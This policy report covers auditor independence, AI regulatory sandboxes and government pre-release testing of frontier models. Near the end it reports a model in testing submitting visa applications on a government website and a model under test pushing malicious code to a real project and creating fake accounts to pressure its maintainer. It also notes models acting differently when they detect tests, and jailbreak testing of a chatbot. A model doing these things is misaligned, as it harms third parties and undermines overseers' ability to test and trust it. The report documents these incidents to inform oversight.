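Under the Illinois law, a developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The best evidence on how this affects audit reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

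### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

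The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
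- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked some plants that had stayed in the old system and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. Under the new system, such false reports were 80% less common, at about 6% of readings.

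Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

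Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no back-checks could keep the money and still invent readings. If auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned, they could still win customers by being known as lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest, and there is some evidence that it helped by itself, though not from a randomised comparison.

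The higher fee alone probably doesn't explain the change. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the new system raised the average fee by only 21,000. In the first year, an auditor could have earned more by taking the higher fee and still not measuring anything.

The experiment also had advantages that an AI audit may lack. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model by then. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. If honest reports had carried no consequences, the plants would have had little reason to cut their pollution.

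### Factory inspections in supply chains

Clothing brands and other large companies often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of them.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid (5.9 per audit rather than 6.5). They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

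The analysis compares audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain these results. But who paid wasn't decided at random, and a factory may be more willing to pay when it expects to pass. Nobody repeated the inspections, so the study doesn't show how many violations the auditors missed.

The effect of payment looks much smaller than in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things, and the Gujarat experiment changed more than who paid the auditors. A scandal may also hurt a large international firm more than a small local one.

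Audit teams also reported about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken seven more training courses. This difference is larger than the one associated with who paid, so a reform that made AI auditors more independent but less expert could make audits worse.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

American companies choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 a separate body has inspected the auditors' work. This body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), publishes how often it finds that an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the largest firms:

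| Share of inspected audits with this deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four largest firms together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Ernst & Young (one of the four) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The rate across all firms the PCAOB inspected was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). For audits of brokerage firms, it was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

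These figures probably make auditing look worse than it is, because inspectors mostly choose audits that seem risky. A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a company restating its accounts. The Center speaks for the audit profession, and companies restate their accounts only when someone finds the error, so this number is only mildly reassuring.

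The improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability that chance explains the four firms' improvement at 1 in 14,000, and suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The article describes its explanation as speculative because the inspection process is confidential. The four firms' rate was only 12% in 2020, so the 8% in 2025 is less unusual than the recent trend suggests.

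Inspection statistics can look the same whether audits have improved or inspections have become more lenient. A regulator that inspected AI auditors could reduce this uncertainty by having a second team review a random sample of its inspections and publishing how often the two teams disagreed.

### New York City's hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool.

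The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but the city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The study explains why nobody can know whether the employers with no audit report on their websites, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law.

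The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this test. Two employers can use the same software, and only one will need an audit because its recruiters give the score more weight. An employer that has published nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* reports that 23 of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions said the law didn't apply to them.

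Gujarat had a milder version of this problem. Roughly three in ten plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, usually claiming to be exempt, and the new system did not change that.

New York auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to publish it. The auditor may have told the client the truth, but the public did not see the results. Withholding an audit can make financial sense because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one violation, whereas evidence of bias could help applicants win a much larger lawsuit. In the reports that the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but the auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold.

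Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors do sometimes publish unwelcome results. But the audits were often poor. About 16% used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores at random, so that audit gave no information about the tool.

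Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that in the worst case 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unlikely, but 28% would still fall below 0.8 if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

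### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

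Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the potential violations concerned the auditors' independence. They write for DCI Consulting, one of three firms that together produced more than half of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so their employer would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the law lets employers decide whether it covers them, so such evidence would be hard to find even if most employers were breaking it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

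Legislators could fix much of this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one. Filing neither would then be a violation, and so would filing a false explanation. The state laws on frontier AI may need something similar, because whom they cover depends on training compute, which developers often keep secret.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

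The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, makes it possible for anyone to see when an audit report is missing. The European Commission publishes a list of the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of them must pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance and publish the report.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Some reached negative conclusions about the companies that had paid for them, so being paid by a company doesn't always stop auditors from criticising it. But because the Act doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' checks, as the colleges did in Gujarat, readers can't tell how many problems the auditors missed or left out.

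### Making AI auditors more independent

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors filed false reports despite certification and a limit on how long they could serve one plant, which suggests that mild reforms may not be enough.

Cooling-off periods, another mild reform, stop an auditor from working for a company or selling it other services for some time before or after an audit. The Digital Services Act sets 12 months on either side for services related to the subject of the audit. This makes it harder for a company to reward a favorable report with a consulting contract, but the company can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. For frontier AI, a strict rule on past employment would also exclude some of the few people who understand the models well.

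Assigning auditors at random stops the company from choosing its own, but it requires several qualified auditors. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest a pool of audit firms that are assigned audits according to their expertise. The company would no longer choose its auditor, but whoever assigned the audits could favour certain firms. A lottery among the firms qualified for a particular audit would deal with both problems.

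Developers could pay for the audits through a common fund. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. The fund would have to pay enough for a proper audit, but that amount is hard to set when auditors have little experience with the more demanding AI Assurance Levels. A flat fee also rewards the auditor who does the least work, so somebody has to check the results.

Those checks could also produce public ratings of auditors. For a compliance audit, a second team could re-examine one claim in five, such as a claim that the developer ran the tests it had promised to run before a release. Safety audits are harder to rate, because two competent teams may get different results from the same model.

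A regulator could instead arrange for a developer to plant known faults and record which ones the auditor finds. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for contracts of this kind. Suppose a good auditor finds 90% of the planted faults and a weak one finds 60%. With ten independent faults, the good auditor has a 74% chance of finding at least nine, and the weak one has a 5% chance. Even a small test would therefore separate them fairly well, provided the planted faults resemble real ones and false alarms count against the auditor.

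The Gujarat results support using these measures together. A law that adopted only one of them, such as a central fund without repeat checks, might not produce a similar improvement.

### Public or private auditors?

Governments could also do the most important audits themselves. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, including aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tend to do more of the work where a failure could seriously hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checks are expensive and the auditor sees sensitive information. They also do more in industries with few companies. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government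 only checks the auditors.

Frontier AI resembles aviation in most of these respects. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit a developer's governance and security and run the tests that need only the model's answers. This division would limit how many outsiders see a model's weights or learn exactly how it could help someone build a weapon. It would also be expensive, since a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for auditing.

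The comparison describes who audits each industry, but it doesn't measure how well they do it. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the risks. Public auditors don't depend on a developer's fees, but they can come under other pressure. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts on the 737 MAX, and a new administration replaced most of the PCAOB's board. A government that tests models itself would therefore also need outside checks. For example, it could let a private team repeat some of its tests and publish any disagreement.

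## What do regulatory sandboxes do, and what have they achieved?

In a regulatory sandbox, officials deal with a company while its product is still on trial, whereas auditors mostly examine what a company has already built. More than 70 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). Many followed the model of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which admitted its first firms in 2016. The schemes differ in what they offer a company and in who bears the risk.

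### Advice, relief from rules, and trials on real users

In some sandboxes, officials mainly give advice. The company describes its product, and officials explain which rules apply and what evidence they would want to see. Nobody outside the company uses the product, so the scheme can't hurt anyone, but officials learn little beyond what the company tells them. A regulator can give such advice with its own staff. Buscemi and colleagues point out that if the sandbox also includes technical tests, the regulator may have to hire outside experts.

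Other sandboxes, such as Utah's, relax rules. The conditions the state attaches to an exemption then replace the protection the law used to give.

Regulators can also use a sandbox to supervise a trial on real users. In the FCA's scheme, firms offer a new financial product to a limited number of customers and need a plan for ending the test without leaving those customers worse off. Only such trials show how a product behaves in use. Many schemes combine trials with advice or relief from rules.

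### An EU sandbox from application to exit report

A small company that wants to test its software for ranking job applicants can apply to its national authority's regulatory sandbox. Under *Article 58* of the EU AI Act, the authority must apply transparent and fair criteria and decide within three months. The company may apply together with an employer that wants to use the software, and small firms normally pay nothing.

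The Commission published draft rules for sandboxes in December 2025. According to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*, they would let authorities charge larger companies and would admit only systems that are not yet on the market or are about to change significantly. An authority therefore could not use a sandbox just to examine a product already in use that has drawn complaints.

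Once admitted to the sandbox, the company agrees a plan with the authority. For this software, the plan might allow three months of tests on old applications, followed by a trial with one employer whose recruiters still read every application. Because the software processes personal data, the data protection authority must take part in the supervision.

Which authorities take part also affects which fines a company can avoid. The sandbox's protection from fines under the AI Act extends to another law only if the authority for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance, according to the amended text at ai-act-law.eu. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* reports that companies fear penalties under other laws, such as the rules on medical devices, for what they do in a sandbox. That fear is justified if the medical device authority did not take part in the supervision.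 A company should therefore settle who will supervise it before testing starts.

The company also remains liable for damage, so an applicant the software unlawfully rejects during the trial can sue. The authority keeps its ordinary power to order corrections. If the tests show the software gives older applicants lower scores, the company has to reduce that risk. If the authority stops the trial because no remedy works, it must inform the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

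At the end of the sandbox, the company gets the exit report and, on request, written proof of what it completed. Neither document replaces the conformity assessment. The exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree.

### How testing outside a sandbox differs

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. The European Commission's *Recital 141* explains that the EU created this route to speed up development but attached guarantees because of the possible consequences for individuals. Article 60 of the Act sets the conditions, and RGPD's *Article 60* reprints its original text.

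| | Inside an EU sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The authority decides on the application within three months, then agrees a plan | The authority approves a testing plan, and in some countries 30 days of silence counts as approval |
| Length | Depends on the project, and the authority may extend it | Up to six months, with one extension of up to six more |
| Fines under the AI Act | None if the company follows the plan and guidance in good faith | No special protection |
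| Liability for damage | Remains | Remains |
| At the end | An exit report that can support a conformity assessment | The company tells the authority the outcome |

Testing outside a sandbox may be quicker, but the company gets less help and must meet strict conditions. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Authorities can inspect the test without warning. After a serious incident, the company must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test until it has done so. It also needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly.

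People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This is difficult with software that ranks job applicants, because an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant while the job is open but not after someone else has started work. A careful trial would therefore have recruiters decide without seeing the software's scores, then compare their decisions with the scores.

For a trial inside a sandbox, the authority may waive the six-month limit. It may also waive a separate condition that protects people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. If it does, their protection depends on the safeguards in the plan.

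The European Union's amendments of July 2026 also let companies test outside a sandbox when their AI is in products such as medical devices and toys. Each member state can choose to allow this testing for AI in machinery, cars and aircraft, but only after setting detailed rules and notifying the Commission.

### The deadline for member states

Every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but in August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up, and 16 had announced no plans. These figures come from the European Parliament's research service, as cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Germany started with a simulated sandbox, which its telecommunications and energy network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, began in May 2025. The regulator published the final report in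 March 2026.

A country can share a sandbox with other countries or join an existing one. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises itself, such as a chatbot from the company that developed its underlying model.

The new date leaves little time for companies that want help before the high-risk rules start. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer applications, its first participants will enter in early November 2027, about a month before the rules for software that ranks job applicants apply on 2 December. Companies that need more time to prepare will have to find a country that opens its sandbox earlier.

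### Spain and the United Kingdom

Spain's government created its sandbox pilot by decree in November 2023, before the AI Act was law. Twelve high-risk systems took part, according to Shaping Tomorrow. The companies practised meeting requirements that did not yet bind them, so protection from fines mattered little. The main public result was a set of compliance guidelines, which Spain drew from the pilot and published in December 2025, as the European Parliamentary Research Service notes. The guidelines are useful to companies that never entered the sandbox, especially while official standards are unfinished, but they don't show whether the 12 systems became safer.

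The UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. It selected five products in December 2024 for a pilot that ended the following spring, and seven more for a second round in late 2025. One product in the pilot lets clinicians ask a language model about national treatment guidelines, and another drafts part of a radiologist's report. Both raise the question of how a company can show that its model rarely invents facts. A third monitors whether AI tools in hospitals become less accurate over time.

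The MHRA uses these products to find gaps in its own rules. This suits a small scheme, because a single product can reveal that a rule makes no sense for language models. But five products are too few to show that the Airlock makes medical AI safer, and each still needs ordinary approval before hospitals can use it as a medical device.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's trial went further by giving an AI system a task that normally requires a licensed professional. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology start-up, could let its system renew prescriptions. The trial covers about 190 common medicines but excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The system checks the patient's prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

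Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone, and they would check fewer after that. California similarly starts driverless cars with a safety driver. This design is safer than a simple trial on a few patients, because a doctor can catch a mistake before anyone takes the medicine.

Still, 250 renewals are not many. By the rule of three, 250 reviews without a serious mistake show only that the rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the doctors would have a 78% chance of seeing none. The state could bring the 1.2% limit down by combining results from different drug classes, but a system that handles blood pressure tablets well may do worse with antidepressants. Doctors who have approved 200 sensible renewals may also read the next 50 less carefully.

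Before the trial, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but diagnosing a new illness is a different task from renewing a prescription, and the system and the clinician could both be wrong when they agree.

The comparison should also include patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. A system that makes a few mistakes could still improve health overall if it prevents enough of these gaps in treatment. To find out, Utah would need to track patients' health as well as how often doctors agree with the system.

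### The Luxembourg assessment tools

Sandboxes that include technical tests need software to run the tests and compare the results. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology is developing an open-source tool for this (Buscemi et al., 2026). Users fill in a form about the AI system, and a language model turns their answers into a standard profile. In internal use, the model sometimes named the wrong sector or left out groups of people the system could affect, so users have to check the profile. They then choose tests from a catalogue, which so far has ten working modules, and the tool puts all results into a common format.

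The researchers tried part of the tool in a pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that prepares countries for their sandboxes. They tested an Italian start-up's chatbot that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments in English, French and Italian. One test measured how well the chatbot completed these assessments in different languages and with different underlying models. The other used a public collection of attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

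A notable share of the tricks worked. The sandbox test led the start-up to add safeguards before release, and in a second run the chatbot resisted more of them. Legal experts then assessed the remaining risk for the exit report.

The pilot is weak evidence for broader claims. Buscemi and colleagues give no figures for the improvement. The second run used the same tricks as the first, so the chatbot may have become better at handling those but not new ones. The EUSAIR consortium stood in for the national authority, so no regulator had to decide whether to act on the results. The part of the tool meant to make tampering with results detectable was not in use.

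The paper also acknowledges that a company that helps choose the tests can make its product look good by leaving out the ones it would fail. The tool lists the chosen tests in its report, so an authority can see what was not tested. The authority can also require a minimum set of tests, which seems the better safeguard, because an official without technical training may not notice that an important test is missing.

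### What the fintech evidence shows

The best evidence on what sandboxes do for companies comes from financial technology. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) studies firms in the FCA's sandbox. Any such study is difficult because the regulator picks promising firms, which might have raised more money anyway. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the paper compares firms that had already entered with those that entered later. Both groups had met the FCA's criteria, which removes much of the difference in quality. The paper also compares participants with similar firms that never took part.

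Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. Cornelli and colleagues find signs that these gains came from investors learning more about the firms and from lower regulatory costs.

This is good evidence that the sandbox helped young companies grow. One remaining doubt is that a firm may apply when it is already preparing to look for investors.

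A firm can attract investment, survive and obtain patents while its customers lose money, so these outcomes are not evidence that sandboxes made customers safer. Investors earn money if a product sells, and a loan app with hidden fees may sell very well. To measure safety, researchers would have to compare complaints, losses or compensation payments between customers of participating firms and customers of similar firms outside the sandbox. For AI products, they could compare the number of serious incidents for a given amount of use.

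### When a small trial limits harm

A sandbox protects the public mainly by keeping a trial small. Whether this works depends on how harm grows with the number of users. In the simplest case, the expected harm of a trial with n users is

F + nh

where h is the average harm per user and F is the expected harm that doesn't depend on how many people take part. Limiting the trial reduces nh but leaves F as it was.

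If a chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 10,000, releasing it to a million people would harm about 100 of them. In a trial limited to 500 people, the expected number harmed is 0.05, so the limit is very effective at reducing harm.

Limiting the size of a sandbox trial works badly for a model that can break into other organisations' computers, since it might do so during the first test. The same is true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one malicious participant is enough. For these dangers, the authority would have to screen the participants, isolate the system and protect its weights, and these measures would matter much more than the size of the trial.

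Even when harm grows with use, a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. A trial of the medical chatbot with 500 users has only a 5% chance of revealing its fault. For a 95% chance, the trial would need about 30,000 users, and on average three of them would be harmed. That average is the same for any fault of this kind, because a rarer fault needs a proportionally larger trial. A company can avoid this trade-off only if someone catches mistakes before they do damage, as Utah's doctors should, or if near misses reveal the fault.

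Some harms grow faster than the number of users. An applicant unfairly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but if every employer in the industry uses the same software, the applicant may not find a job at all. A sandbox trial with one employer would be fairly safe, but it would reveal almost nothing about this problem.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that sandboxes select for easy cases. Participation is usually voluntary, and the regulator chooses among the applicants. In its first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applications, and 41 firms were ready to test. If most participants then do well, the selection may be the reason. Spain chose 12 high-risk systems, which shows that a regulator can admit harder cases, although companies with something to hide will still stay away. A regulator with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them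 by lottery and later compare those admitted with those turned away. This would also give the best evidence so far on whether sandboxes work.

Customers may also mistake a place in a sandbox for official approval. The fintech study lends this worry some support, because investors seem to treat admission as useful information about a firm. Investors can read the conditions, but patients and job applicants probably won't. The EU responds that an exit report doesn't certify compliance. But companies can veto publication, so the public will see more of the favourable reports than of the critical ones. It would be better to publish a short summary of every report, including the tests the company failed but leaving out trade secrets.

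Sandboxes also bring officials close to the companies they supervise. After months of helping a start-up, an official may hesitate to suspend its trial. The AI Act adds to the pressure by requiring authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that authorities will have unequal resources and that companies might choose a less strict sandbox. Common EU rules should narrow these differences, and liability for damage gives companies a reason to be careful even under a lenient authority. Regulators need close contact with companies to understand new technology, but an authority could have one team advise the company and another decide on suspension and later enforcement.

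The hardest objection to answer is that twelve systems in Spain, five in the first round of the Airlock and one chatbot in the Luxembourg work are too few to support general claims about safety. Supporters can fairly reply that one case is enough to find a fault or an unworkable rule. Broader claims would require authorities to record their results in a comparable form, as the Luxembourg tool is meant to do. If each of the 27 EU countries admitted ten systems a year, the Commission could compare 270 results annually, provided the companies agreed to let it see their exit reports.

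## Who tests the most capable models before release, and who can stop them?

A small sandbox trial gives little protection against the most dangerous abilities, so governments try to test the most capable models before anyone outside the developer can use them. The US and the UK do this by agreement with developers, and their testers cannot block a release.

### Government testers in the US and the UK

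The American testers work at a small Commerce Department centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. President Biden had ordered developers of powerful models to run safety tests and share the results with the government before release. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In May 2026 his administration announced agreements to assess models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the news site PPC Land, but other developers don't have to sign one.

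The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator. Among other things, its staff study whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons, and how easily users can get round the safeguards. Companies voluntarily give the institute access to their models.

Testers who receive a model with its safeguards on can find out how hard the product is to misuse. They need a version without safeguards to find out what someone could do after defeating them or stealing the model's weights. Government testers could draw on classified knowledge of weapons and attacks, which private auditors mostly lack. But the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for this don't yet exist in usable form, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology.

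A government can have influence without the legal power to block a model. In June 2026 the European Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to its Mythos model. Anthropic had first told the Commission that the company needed US permission to share the model, according to CNBC's sources, cited by PPC Land.

### The executive order of June 2026

Mythos also prompted a new American policy. In April, Anthropic announced that the model could find serious security flaws in widely used software. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

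Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose some of those partners together.

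The whole process is voluntary, and the order expressly doesn't authorise any licence or permit for new models. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only a week.

An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft on 21 May because he feared it could weaken America's lead over China, O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

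The length of the window affects what a test can show. Suppose a realistic attempt at a cyberattack takes a model two days, and testers can run 50 independent attempts at once. If none succeeds, the rule of three gives these limits on the model's true success rate:

| Window | Attempts | Success rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 350 | 0.9% |
| 30 days | 750 | 0.4% |
| 90 days | 2,250 | 0.13% |

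With more computing power, testers could make up for lost days here by running more attempts in parallel. Computing power helps less with work that people have to do, such as reading through what the model did or running trials with novices.

The order's benchmark covers only cyberattacks. A week later, Amodei argued that the government should make testing compulsory for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

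Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that the NSA director has so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect because outsiders can't check why one model qualifies and another doesn't. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the general criteria or the list of participating companies.

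The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework. It did not publish the document or the measures it would use, or say when companies would start, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects the leading American companies to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later. But Craig McDonogh, a consultant whom PPC Land also quotes, points out that companies that do little testing can decline without consequences. Chinese developers are unlikely to submit their models. The framework will therefore probably cover most of the strongest American models and miss the developers who take the least care.

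### How independent is the US centre?

CAISSI has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per employee, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since also served as acting director.

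The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026).

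The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

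These accounts rely on anonymous officials, and none shows that anyone has changed a result. But without published reports, outsiders couldn't tell if someone had. Publishing at least a summary of each test, with the classified details removed, would be a simple safeguard and wouldn't require moving the centre out of the government.

### What a test before release can miss

A model that seems harmless alone can become dangerous when someone connects it to other software. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of a model that is unremarkable in isolated tests but becomes a powerful hacking tool in an automated system with access to real networks. Testers can try some of these combinations, but customers will build many more. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so good results can overstate how safe they will be in use.

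A test tied to release can also come too late, because developers use new models internally for weeks or months before selling them, and some accidents happen then. In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its models in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The White House then announced that AI companies must report and fix such incidents, but specified no penalty for those that don't, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The original report was *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

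### When the test itself is dangerous

Government testers can cause incidents too. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. The institute says no harm resulted.

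It later replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, though, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Testers therefore can't keep a test within bounds by relying on a model's stated judgement or by telling it who is real.

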